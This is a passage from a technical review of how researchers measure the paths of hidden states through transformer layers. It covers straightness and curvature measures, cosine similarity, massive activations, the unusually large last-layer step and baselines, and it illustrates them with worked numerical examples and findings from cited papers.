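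The number of points differs too. A path across layers has the same number of points for every text, but a path across words grows with the text, and longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. If each step has length 1 and a random direction, $n$ steps give a path of length $n$ that typically ends only about $\sqrt{n}$ from where it began. The path is about 3 times as long as the direct distance after 9 steps, and about 10 times as long after 100. Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder programming, mathematics and logic problems led to longer answers, whose paths looked less direct. After they removed the effect of length statistically, harder problems had more direct paths in all three subjects.

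A study of depth in a single model avoids this problem, but it returns when researchers compare models with different numbers of layers.

### Length and straightness

A path of four points in a plane is enough to show how the measures work. Suppose that a model has three layers and hidden states with only two coordinates, and that it moves a token through

$$(3,0) \to (3,4) \to (6,8) \to (9,8)$$

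The steps $v_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ are (0, 4), (3, 4) and (3, 0). Their lengths are 4, 5 and 3. Fernando and Guitchounts call the length of a step its velocity, and so do Damirchi and colleagues, who add an acceleration (the change in step length, here 1 and then −2) and a jerk (the change in acceleration, here −3). The path length is the sum of the step lengths:

$$\text{path length} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert = 4 + 5 + 3 = 12$$

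The direct distance from (3, 0) to (9, 8) is $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$. Dividing the path length by this distance gives the straightness ratio, 12/10 = 1.2, which would be 1 for a straight path. He and colleagues call this ratio the length-to-chord ratio. Gjølbye and colleagues use its inverse, which they call directness. It is 0.83 here and can't exceed 1.

A single long step can dominate this ratio. If the third layer added (300, 0) instead of (3, 0), the path would be 309 long and the direct distance about 303, so the ratio would fall to 1.02. By this measure the path would be almost straight, although it would turn through the same angles as before.

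The line-shape score removes this effect by giving every step the same length. Aubry and colleagues took it from work on deep networks by Gai and Zhang in 2021. It shrinks or stretches each step to length 1, lays the new steps end to end from the same starting point, and divides their number by the distance they cover:

$$\tilde h_0 = h_0, \qquad \tilde h_l = \tilde h_{l-1} + \frac{h_l - h_{l-1}}{\lVert h_l - h_{l-1} \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{LSS} = \frac{L}{\lVert \tilde h_L - \tilde h_0 \rVert}$$

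In the example, the steps become (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). They add up to (1.6, 1.8), which has length 2.41, so the score is 3/2.41, or about 1.25. The version with the step of 300 gets the same score. The score is 1 only if all steps point the same way, and it has no upper limit, because steps of length 1 can nearly cancel out.

Equal weighting has the opposite weakness, because a layer that barely moves the vector counts as much as one that moves it far, and the direction of a tiny step may be mostly rounding error. The score also depends on whether the path ends before or after the final norm. Aubry and colleagues describe the norm as part of the last layer, so their paths end at a different point from those of Sarfati and colleagues.

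### Turning angles and the meanings of "curvature"

The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next:

$$\theta_l = \arccos \frac{v_{l-1} \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_{l-1} \rVert \, \lVert v_l \rVert}$$

At (3, 4), the cosine is (0·3 + 4·4)/(4·5) = 0.8, which corresponds to 36.9 degrees. At (6, 8), it is (3·3 + 4·0)/(5·3) = 0.6, or 53.1 degrees. The average turning angle in the example is 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. Pandey and colleagues use radians. A path with $L$ steps has $L-1$ turning angles, so GPT-2 has 11 per token.

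In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, typically within about two degrees. A 90-degree turning angle therefore means that the second layer's contribution is unrelated in direction to the first layer's, even though the same angle looks like a sharp corner on paper. Above 90 degrees, the second layer's contribution partly cancels the first layer's.

Many papers report "curvature", and the word covers at least five formulas. This is what they give at the two inner points of the example:

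| Formula | At (3, 4) | At (6, 8) | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle, in radians | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Cosine of the turning angle | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| One minus that cosine | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Acceleration over squared speed | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0 if the steps are equally long |
| Menger curvature | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 |

Pandey and colleagues use the angle, as do Hosseini and colleagues for paths across words. He and colleagues use one minus the cosine. Damirchi and colleagues define "directional curvature" as the cosine itself. They write that higher values mean more abrupt turns, but their formula gives the reverse, since the cosine is 1 on a straight path and falls as the turn gets sharper. Comparing their values with another group's requires reversing the scale.

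Damirchi and colleagues also define a "kinematic curvature", the length of the acceleration divided by the square of the speed. The acceleration is the difference between two successive steps, and the speed is the length of the second. If the steps are (0, 4) and (3, 4), the acceleration is (3, 0), with length 3, and the speed is 5, so the curvature is 3/25 = 0.12. This measure depends on changes of speed as well as turning, so the steps (1, 0) and (2, 0) get a curvature of 1/4 even though they lie on one straight line. It also becomes very large when a step is short, even if the turn is mild.

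Menger curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. It equals four times the area of the triangle they form, divided by the product of the triangle's side lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues use the spread of this curvature along the path to measure how unevenly the path bends. Hosseini and colleagues first rescale every step to length 1. With steps of that length, the Menger curvature is exactly $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the turning angle, so for a single turn it contains the same information as the angle.

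Two formulas can rank single turns in the same order, yet their averages can rank whole paths differently. A path with two 45-degree turns has the same average angle as a path with one turn of 0 degrees and one of 90 degrees, but the average of one minus the cosine is 0.29 for the first path and 0.50 for the second.

### Cosine similarity between adjacent layers

The cosine similarity between adjacent layers compares the hidden states themselves, whereas the turning angle compares the steps between them:

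$$c_l = \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two states depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. In the example, the three values are 0.60, 1.00 and 0.98. The second layer takes the longest step on the path, from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and doubles the vector's length, but the cosine is 1.00, the same as if the layer had done nothing.

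A high cosine is therefore not a reliable sign that a layer is inactive. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers in the later part of a model as "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95 percent, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. But a layer can make a substantial change, adding a vector a third as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, and the cosine will still be about 0.95.

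One simple alternative is to divide the length of the step by the length of the state it starts from:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this relative step for models that fill in the missing words of a text over several rounds. In the example, the relative steps are 1.33, 1.00 and 0.30, which clearly shows the doubling. The paper also compares each step with the remaining direction to the final hidden state. If we use a cosine for this comparison, the example gives 0.80, 0.94 and 1. The last value is always 1 because the last step goes straight to the final hidden state.

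A vector's length affects how much later layers can turn it, even though the final norm divides length out before the prediction. The third layer adds (3, 0) to (6, 8) and turns the vector by 11.5 degrees. If the second layer had done nothing, the same (3, 0) added to (3, 4) would have turned it by 19.4 degrees. The second layer's doubling therefore reduced the third layer's turn, even though the cosine for the second layer was exactly 1.

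Evidence from larger models also suggests that length matters. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a score that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the size of hidden-state changes across layers and tokens. Replacing distances with cosines made the score much worse for the Qwen3 reasoning models, and one cosine version often fell below chance. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine versions were sometimes as good or better, so neither measure can safely replace the other.

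Shibata and colleagues convert the cosine into a displacement that runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions:

$$\Psi_l = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c_{l-1}) = \frac{1 - c_{l-1}}{2}$$

Here $\Psi_l$ belongs to layer $l$, which turns $h_{l-1}$ into $h_l$. The displacements in the example are 0.20, 0 and 0.01, and perpendicular states would give 0.5. The group describes the displacement as a change in angular distance, but it isn't proportional to the angle. The first layer turns the vector by 53.1 degrees and the third by 11.5, a ratio of less than 5, while their displacements differ by a factor of 20. On a chart of displacements, small turns therefore look flatter than they would on a chart of angles.

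To capture a sudden change near the end of the model, Shibata and colleagues add up the increases in displacement from a chosen layer to the last one and multiply by 100:

$$\zeta_l = 100 \sum_{k=l}^{L} \max(0, \Psi_k - \Psi_{k-1})$$

In the example, the only increase is from 0 to 0.01 at the third layer, which gives a jump rate of 1. The group regards values of 10 or more as large.

### Rotating, moving and stretching the space

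The coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary. In a model with RMSNorm, such as Llama-3.2-1B, we could fold the norm's trained scales into the matrices that read the hidden states, rotate every hidden state and everything the layers write, and apply the reverse rotation inside those matrices, without changing the predictions. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as the residual stream having no privileged basis. A measure of shape should therefore give the same result when we apply the same rotation at every layer, as all the measures above do.

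They differ in how they respond to other changes:

| Measure | Double every point | Add one vector to every point | Stretch one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length, path length | doubles | same | changes |
| Straightness ratio, turning angle, line-shape score | same | same | changes |
| Adjacent cosine, displacement, relative step | same | changes | changes |
| Acceleration over squared speed, Menger curvature | halves | same | changes |

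The second column of results matters in practice because a model's hidden states can share a large common component. If we add (10, 10) to all four points of the example, the steps stay the same, but the adjacent cosines go from 0.60, 1.00 and 0.98 to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00, so every layer seems to leave the vector almost unchanged.

Stretching one coordinate changes every measure. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the turning angles go from 36.9 and 53.1 degrees to 82.4 and 7.6, so the first turn becomes the sharper one. The path has hardly changed in any meaningful sense, but the first coordinate now outweighs the other. Trained models often have a few coordinates that outweigh the rest in this way because their values are very large. He and colleagues deliberately rescale coordinates when they standardize paths across words, so their values for those paths aren't comparable with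 values from unscaled states.

Rescaling each layer by a different amount is a more drastic change. Some researchers want to do it because hidden states tend to get longer with depth. If we scale each of the four points to length 1, the second and third become the same point, (0.6, 0.8), so the second step disappears and neither turning angle is defined. The remaining steps no longer equal what the layers added. Quemy rescales each layer's states only to choose a common set of 16 axes, so that the later layers don't dominate the choice, and then projects the original states onto those axes.

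### Comparing models of different depth and width

Layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 and the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so comparing models by layer number makes little sense. Researchers usually compare relative depth. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) finds the layer at which a model's prediction for a token settles and divides its number by $L-1$, which puts six models of different depths on one scale from 0 to 1. If the embedding is entry 0, the equivalent for entry $l$ is $l/L$, so entry 6 of GPT-2 lines up with entry 8 of Llama-3.2-1B. This convention doesn't establish that two models do the same work at the same fraction of their depth.

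Models compared by relative depth can still have different numbers of points, which changes the measures. If a two-layer model followed the example's path but went straight from (3, 0) to (6, 8), its path length would be 11.5 instead of 12 and its straightness ratio 1.15 instead of 1.2. It would have one turning angle of 69.4 degrees, where the three-layer model has two that average 45. For the same reason, the path through all 64 points that Fernando and Guitchounts record can't be shorter than the path through every other one, and will generally be longer.

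For $L$ steps in unrelated directions, the line-shape score is about $\sqrt{L}$. This reference value is 3.5 for GPT-2, 4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A trajectory with a score of 4 would be no straighter than random in Llama-3.2-1B but clearly straighter than random in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{L}$ before comparing models removes the part of the difference due to the number of steps. The straightness ratio has the same reference value only if the steps are about equally long.

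If the typical coordinate changes by the same amount in two models, step length grows with the square root of width, so a step in 2,048 dimensions is about 1.6 times as long as a step in 768. Raw path lengths from models of different width should therefore not be compared. Angles and ratios of lengths don't have this problem, although angles between random directions cluster more tightly around 90 degrees in the wider model.

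None of these measures can tell us whether two models represent texts in a similar way. We can't take the cosine between a vector of 768 numbers and one of 2,048, and even between GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which have the same width, the result would be meaningless because their coordinates are unrelated. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gets around this by comparing how each model arranges a whole set of texts. We run the same $N$ texts through both models and collect one hidden state per text, which gives a table $X_A$ with $N$ rows for the first model and a table $X_B$ with $N$ rows for the second. After subtracting the average of each column, we compute the dot product of every pair of rows within each table. That gives two grids of $N$ by $N$ numbers, whatever the widths of the models, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two grids:

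$$K_A = X_A X_A^{\top}, \quad K_B = X_B X_B^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert \, \lVert K_B \rVert}$$

If one model places three texts at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places them at −2, 0 and 2 along some direction in a thousand-dimensional space, their CKA is 1. If the second model swaps the last two texts, CKA drops to 0.25. CKA doesn't change if we rotate either space, multiply all its vectors by the same number, or shift them all by the same amount. Comparing every entry in GPT-2's trajectory with every entry in Llama-3.2-1B's would give a 13 by 17 table of CKA values. If entries at the same relative depth are similar, the values along the table's diagonal should be high.

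CKA needs many texts. With 150 texts, two sets of random vectors of widths 768 and 2,048 would score about 0.88, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes the two grids look alike. With 10,000 texts, the score falls to about 0.11. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) also notes earlier findings that outliers can distort CKA. It argues that a simple cosine for each input is enough within a single model, because the additive updates keep the coordinates aligned from layer to layer. In a vision transformer, the average cosine between each layer and the last followed the same pattern as CKA. The paper subtracts each layer's average vector before taking the cosine, so its values differ from the raw cosines that Shibata and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues report.

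## What can distort the measurements?

The measures in the previous section sum or average over layers, tokens and coordinates. In a trained model, the values differ so much in size that a few can determine the result. Steps are longer in late layers than in early ones, the first token's vector can be many times longer than the others, and the last saved step often differs from the rest. Also, in hundreds of dimensions, even a path that turns at random can have angles and scores that seem meaningful.

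### Late layers take longer steps

Hidden states get longer as they pass through a model. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured 4.3-fold growth across the layers they analyzed in the smallest GPT-2, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B.

If GPT-2's hidden states and the steps between them both grow by a factor of about 1.13 in each of its 12 layers, the last three steps make up 40 percent of the path length and the first three only 13 percent. Two texts that the model processes very differently in its first three layers could then still have almost the same path length.

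Some growth follows simply from adding vectors. Two steps with unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. For $L$ unrelated steps $s_1, \dots, s_L$ of length 1, this gives

$$\lVert s_1 + \dots + s_L \rVert^2 \approx L, \qquad \lVert s_1 + \dots + s_L \rVert \approx \sqrt{L}$$

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this result to explain why later layers add more. The next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to have a real effect on the sum, such as overwriting it. Training penalizes large weights, so the larger outputs probably come from the trained scales in each layer's norms. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a review, cites a 2023 analysis by Heimersheim and Turner that found similar growth in the matrices that write into the residual stream,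 so the growth may have more than one source.

Twelve unrelated steps of equal length would already give 3.5-fold growth, not far from GPT-2's 4.3, so telling whether the growth is learned requires looking at how it changes from layer to layer. A random sum grows by a smaller factor at each layer. Aubry and colleagues found that in most trained models the length grows exponentially, by a roughly constant factor per layer. In untrained models, the steps were about equally long. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, growth slowed with depth early in training and became close to exponential as training went on, especially between layers 5 and 20. So the imbalance between early and late layers comes largely from training.

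The growth in hidden-state length may even be useful to the model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that it is part of a learned code for depth, which the network expresses through the trained scales of its normalization layers. The evidence is indirect. Replacing each layer's separate scales with one shared set, stretched and rotated by a few depth-dependent numbers, improved the accuracy of image models by up to 0.9 percentage points. This shows that a simple pattern across depth is enough for the scales, but not that a layer uses the length of its input to determine its depth.

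The safest remedy is to leave the hidden states unchanged and summarize them differently. A chart of step length by layer shows where the total comes from. The relative step, which is each step's length divided by the length of the state it starts from, corrects for the growth. Rescaling the states also corrects for it but distorts the steps, as the previous section showed.

Growth also affects cosines between neighboring hidden states, because much of the extra length comes from a component shared by all tokens. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) splits the average squared length of the states at each layer into a part due to their mean and a part due to their spread around it. The mean's share increased with depth in six models, including GPT-2. A larger share pushes these cosines toward 1, as in the previous section's example. Subtracting each layer's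 mean before taking the cosine corrects for this.

### One token can dominate an average

If the first token of a ten-token text has a hidden state of length 3,000 and the other nine have hidden states of length 100, the first token contributes a vector of length 300 to the average. The other nine together contribute at most 90, if they all point the same way, and about 30 if their directions are unrelated. The average path is then essentially the first token's path. In GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, so its path contains no information about the rest of the text.

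A few extreme values can dominate the length of a hidden-state vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama 2 7B, a hidden state for a short sentence, with about 40,000 numbers, contained at most four of them. The two largest were 2,622 and 1,547, and the median was 0.2. A vector containing both would be more than 3,000 long, whereas an ordinary vector of 4,096 numbers with that median would have a length of about 20.

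Massive activations sit in a few fixed coordinates and usually appear suddenly. In Llama 2 7B, they emerged at layer 2, stayed almost constant until layer 30 and then shrank. An average over tokens would therefore make one very long step early and another near the end, even if the tokens without massive activations moved smoothly.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B reach about 400. To rule out any influence of meaning, the researchers fed the model five random tokens without a start marker, and repeated this five times with new tokens. The massive activations still appeared at the first token. They came from the feed-forward step of the second layer, so they show up in the change from entry 1 to entry 2 of the saved states.

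Mao and colleagues then traced the cause to a single coordinate of the normalized vector that entered that feed-forward step. For the first token, coordinate 894 was 8.8, while no other coordinate exceeded 2 in size. For the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. To test whether this coordinate was responsible, they filled the input with random numbers, some of them very large, and moved the largest one to coordinate 894. Massive activations appeared in the output, but not when they moved the largest number to coordinate 0 or 1742 instead. Because they changed the input and observed the effect, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

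Sun and colleagues classify GPT-2 as having massive activations only at the first token. Removing that token from the average solves only part of the problem. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found unusually large values in the same few coordinates at every position in the 24-layer GPT-2, with the most extreme ones at the first token. These coordinates affect distances and angles more than the others do, for every token.

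Kaul and colleagues measured how extreme the values in a hidden state are using kurtosis, which is about 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are far larger than the rest. They trained GPT-2-style models with different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, a standard choice for language models, 70 with a related method and about 3 with plain gradient descent. They therefore regard the extreme values as a by-product of how the model learned, with no meaningful connection to the text.

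Models can be trained without massive activations, but a model that already has them depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 2 7B, only at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 percent, and its text prediction broke down completely. Replacing them with their average values had no noticeable effect, so they act as constants. Researchers should therefore remove these outliers from the saved states when computing a measure, not from the running model.

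Which tokens to remove depends on the model. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first token alone in Llama 2 13B, at the first token and the first period or line break in Llama 2 7B, and also at commas and words such as "and" or "of" in Mistral 7B. Adding a start marker can also change which tokens are affected. In *House of Cards* (2024), the word "Summer" at the beginning of a text had massive activations in Llama 2 7B. When a start marker came before "Summer", they appeared at the marker instead, and they still appeared at the first period.

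It is easiest to look at the lengths of all tokens before averaging anything:

```python
out.hidden_states[6][0].norm(dim=-1)    # one length per token
```

If one or two numbers are many times larger than the others, the average should exclude those tokens, and the study should state which ones it left out. Measuring each token's path separately and taking the median also helps, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are. Studies that follow only the last token mostly avoid massive activations, unless the text is very short or ends in an affected token, but they don't avoid outlying coordinates. To check whether those coordinates change the result, a researcher can compute the measure with and without the few largest.

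### The last step is unusually large

In many models, the last layer seems to turn the hidden state much more than the layers before it. Shibata and colleagues measured this in eight open-weight models on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. They used the previous section's displacement and jump rate, which gives increases in displacement in hundredths.

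For Llama-3.2-1B, the jump rate at the last layer was 20.6, so that layer's displacement was 0.206 higher than the previous layer's and its cosine was 0.41 lower. If the second-to-last layer had a cosine of 0.95, the last layer would have a cosine of 0.54 and would turn the vector by about 57 degrees. Most of the middle layers in these models had displacements below 0.1.

The group also measured the jump at intermediate checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

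| Share of training completed | Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

The jump grew throughout training in all four. It also depended on the number of training updates. A model with 170 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in 20,000 updates, had a jump rate of 1.93. An identical model trained on the same tokens in 200,000 smaller updates reached 7.24.

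Shibata and colleagues suspect that the middle layers do too little, which leaves too much work to the last one. To test this, they trained new models with a penalty on displacement that was heaviest for the last layers. The jump disappeared, whereas a penalty on the last layer alone moved it to the layer before. The average score on nine standard tests rose slightly, from 47.5 to 48.5 percent in the 170-million-parameter model and from 60.2 to 60.8 percent in one with 3.4 billion. Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, the small model gained 0.41 points on average, but the ordinary model did better in three of the ten. Good performance does not require a large last step, but the evidence that removing it helps is modest.

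Sarfati and colleagues also found an anomaly at the last layer when they tried to predict a token's position at a later layer from its position at an earlier one. In Llama-3.2-1B this worked up to layer 15, but at layer 16, the last, both the average error and its spread departed from the pattern. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B had the same problem at their last layers. The researchers couldn't identify the cause but conjectured that fine-tuning might be responsible, since it could affect the first and last layers most.

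Fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the jump. Shibata and colleagues found that the jump grew during the initial training of Pythia and OLMo, and that fine-tuning the 3.4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions barely changed its jump rate, from 5.21 to 5.14.

The final norm may also distort the measurements. Sarfati and colleagues say their paths exclude it, but they also say they collected the vectors from the library's `hidden_states`, whose last entry comes after the norm in both GPT-2 and Llama. Unless their code replaces that entry, their last point is a normalized vector. Shibata and colleagues define the last hidden state as the vector before the norm, but they don't specify how they extracted it from the open-weight models, so the value of 20.6 may also have been computed from normalized vectors.

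The norm distorts some measures more than others. The RMSNorm in Llama-3.2-1B divides the whole vector by one number and then multiplies each coordinate by its own trained scale. The division changes the vector's length, which affects step lengths and prediction errors but not cosines. Unequal scales can change the vector's direction a lot, especially if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose a layer moves a vector from (10, 5) to (10, 6), a turn of 4.4 degrees. If the norm's scales are 0.2 and 1, the saved vector points along (2, 6), which is 45 degrees from (10, 5). The displacement rises from almost zero to 0.15, and the jump rate rises by about 15 points.

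The final norm may explain part of the jump, but several observations suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. In the models that Shibata and colleagues trained, where their equations place the norm after the last hidden state, the jump rates were between 5 and 7, a quarter to a third of the value for Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-7B, the jump occurred at the second-to-last layer, which the final norm can't affect. Sarfati and colleagues reported no anomaly for GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B, although the library saves their last states after the norm too. A direct test would be to save the raw $h_{16}$ of Llama-3.2-1B with a hook and compute the jump rate and the prediction error with both the raw and normalized vectors.

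Massive activations can't explain much of the jump rate, even though they shrink near the end of a model. A single token's displacement can't exceed 1, so in an 80-token text, the first token could add at most 1.25 percentage points to the average jump rate.

Until someone runs the test, a study should use the raw last state or report its results with and without the final step. Quemy reports both for Pythia-160M, treating the last saved step as a combination of the last layer and the final norm. The main finding, that a curved rule predicts the steps better than a linear one, held for all 12 steps and for the 11 that the norm doesn't affect. The margin was largest at the last step, as we would expect if the norm exaggerated an effect that was already there.

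### Random directions are almost perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically deviates from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so in GPT-2's 768 dimensions they are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. A random walk, whose steps have unrelated directions, therefore turns by about 90 degrees at every layer. Its line-shape score is about $\sqrt{L}$, because $L$ steps of length 1 end only about $\sqrt{L}$ from the start.

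A path through GPT-2's layers can be fairly direct even when its average turning angle is 80 degrees, which is close to random. Suppose its 12 steps had equal length and every pair were 80 degrees apart. The small components that the steps shared would add up, while the unrelated parts would largely cancel. With 132 ordered pairs of different steps and a cosine of 0.174, the squared distance from start to end would be 12 + 132 × 0.174 ≈ 35, in units of squared step length. The line-shape score would be 12/5.9, or about 2.0, compared with 3.5 for a random walk. If only neighboring steps shared a direction and the rest were unrelated, the same average angle would give a score of about 3.0. Both the angle and the score are therefore worth reporting, each next to its random-walk value.

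Aubry and colleagues found an average line-shape score of 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained models of the same kinds. Random walks with the same layer counts as the models they list would average about 5.8. The trained paths are therefore straighter than chance, but comparing them with untrained models exaggerates the difference. The untrained paths cover even less net distance than a random walk, so some of their steps partly cancel.

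A random walk in all 768 dimensions is also an easy baseline to beat, because real hidden states don't use all dimensions equally. For Pythia-160M, Quemy found that 16 axes contained 83 percent of the variation in the word-averaged states, with each layer weighted equally. Random directions confined to 16 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by about 14 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees in 768 dimensions, so a turn of 80 degrees would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline pairs the model's step at one layer for one text with its step at the next layer for another text. These pairs have the same lengths and outlying coordinates as the real ones. If their angles are the same as those within a text, the turn is common to all texts and reflects what the layers do on average.

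### What each baseline rules out

A baseline preserves some features of the original measurement and destroys others. If the baseline gives the same result, the destroyed features can't be responsible for it.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | A claim that fails if the result stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | architecture, additive updates | everything learned | "The model learned this" |
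| Shuffled layers | the steps themselves | their order | "The layers work in sequence toward something" |
| Random tokens | the trained weights | grammar and meaning | "This reflects what the text means" |
| Shuffled labels | the hidden states and the set of labels | the link between them | "This measure separates the two groups" |

Untrained models show what the architecture produces by itself. When Sarfati and colleagues reset the weights of their 24-layer GPT-2 to random values, the paths for different texts became straight and nearly parallel. The statistical pattern they had found in the trained model disappeared, so it depends on the learned weights. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths followed their usual course through the trained half, then stayed near the point they had reached, drifting only slightly.

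The straight paths seem to contradict the high line-shape scores that Aubry and colleagues found in untrained models. The two groups used different models, but the difference in what they measured is a more likely reason. Sarfati and colleagues describe paths plotted along a few main axes, where a small movement common to all texts is easy to see. The line-shape score uses all dimensions, where the unrelated parts of the steps dominate. A baseline therefore needs to use exactly the same measure as the result it tests.

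Researchers can shuffle layers in two ways. They can put the recorded steps in random order and rebuild the path from the same starting point. This is a sensible baseline for turning angles but useless for several other measures, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In the previous section's example, the steps (0, 4), (3, 4) and (3, 0) gave an average turn of 45 degrees. Swapping the last two raises it to 72 degrees, but the path length, the straightness ratio and the line-shape score don't change. Researchers can also run the model with its layers in a different order. Each layer then receives inputs unlike those it had in training, so this tests the effect of a disruption and reveals little about the shape of the model's normal paths.

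A random-token test keeps the model's weights the same but feeds it gibberish. Sarfati and colleagues found that gibberish followed nearly the same path through GPT-2 as sentences from Thoreau's *Walden*, so the shared path can't reflect meaning. But a linear classifier could tell the two sets of paths apart at every layer, so the text does affect them. Random tokens are an extreme comparison because they differ from ordinary text in word frequency and grammar as well as meaning. Shuffling the words of real sentences is a better test of whether word order matters because it keeps the word frequencies the same.

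Shuffling the labels guards against chance findings. A probe for GPT-2 has 768 weights, one per coordinate, so if it is trained on 150 hidden states, it can almost always separate them perfectly, even if their labels are random. The probe should therefore be tested on texts it hasn't seen, and its accuracy compared with that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling also works without a probe. If paths for true statements are 5 percent longer than paths for false ones, we can reassign the labels at random 1,000 times. If 200 of these shuffles produce a difference at least as large, the original difference is weak evidence. Shuffling won't reveal whether a real difference has an uninteresting cause, such as the true statements being longer. Matching the two groups for length before measuring rules out that cause.

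A result that shows no difference from a baseline also needs a check, because the method may be too weak to detect one. Quemy tested whether hidden states move toward regions where many other hidden states lie, by comparing each step with the estimated direction of increasing density. As a baseline, Quemy paired each step with the direction estimated for another token. For individual hidden states, the average cosine was only 0.05 higher with the correct pairing. The same test gave 0.90 on artificial data designed to follow the density, so the method could have detected a strong effect.

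## How straight are the paths, and how large are the steps?

In the broadest survey of path shapes, Aubry and colleagues concluded that training makes hidden-state paths more linear. Another group found that paths in a different family of models are more roundabout than random paths, and a third group found that a single matrix can almost turn one layer's hidden states into the next layer's. These results seem to conflict, partly because "linear" sometimes describes the shape of a path and sometimes the kind of function a layer computes.

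### A survey of more than 30 models

In a study presented at ICLR 2025, Aubry and colleagues ran 1,200 prompts from six standard tests through models ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, to 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with 80. Ten of the models have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer: the four sizes of GPT-2, Qwen1.5-0.5B, two Pythia models, OLMo 1B and two of Microsoft's Phi models. They didn't test OPT-125M or Llama-3.2-1B.

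The previous section gave average line-shape scores of 4.25 for trained models, 6.54 for untrained models, and 5.8 for random walks of the same depths. These averages combine models of very different depths, and a random walk's score depends on depth. It would be 3.5 in the smallest GPT-2 and 8.9 in an 80-layer Llama, so a path scoring 4.25 would be less straight than a random walk in the first model and much straighter than one in the second.

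The most common depth in the panel is 32 layers. This is what the average scores would mean for a model of that depth, if each step had length 1:

| Path of 32 steps | Line-shape score | Distance from start to end | Typical angle between any two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 32 | 0° |
| Trained average | 4.25 | 7.5 | 88.6° |
| Random walk | 5.66 | 5.7 | 90° |
| Untrained average | 6.54 | 4.9 | 90.5° |

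The angles are calculated from the distances, assuming that every pair of steps has the same cosine. As in the previous section's GPT-2 example, small shared components add up, so a tilt of 1.4 degrees from perpendicular is enough to take the trained path a third farther than a random walk. Other arrangements could give the same score. For example, if only neighboring steps were aligned, the angle between them would be about 66 degrees.

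The paths are straighter than chance, but one that ends 7.5 units from its start after 32 steps isn't linear in any ordinary sense. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the score improved during training in both early and late layers. But even the image-recognition networks that Aubry and colleagues cite for comparison score between 2 and 3, although they differ in depth and width.

The paths look much straighter in the group's plots. In Llama 3 70B and two other large models, the tokens seem to move outward along clear lines. Each plot shows only two axes, which the researchers chose from the last layer's hidden states, so it leaves out movement in the thousands of other directions.

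### Do the steps grow exponentially?

Aubry and colleagues call the growth they found "exponential spacing", which suggests that each step is longer than the last by a constant factor. They actually measured the lengths of the hidden states. For each layer they computed

$$\alpha_l = \ln \frac{\lVert h_l \rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}$$

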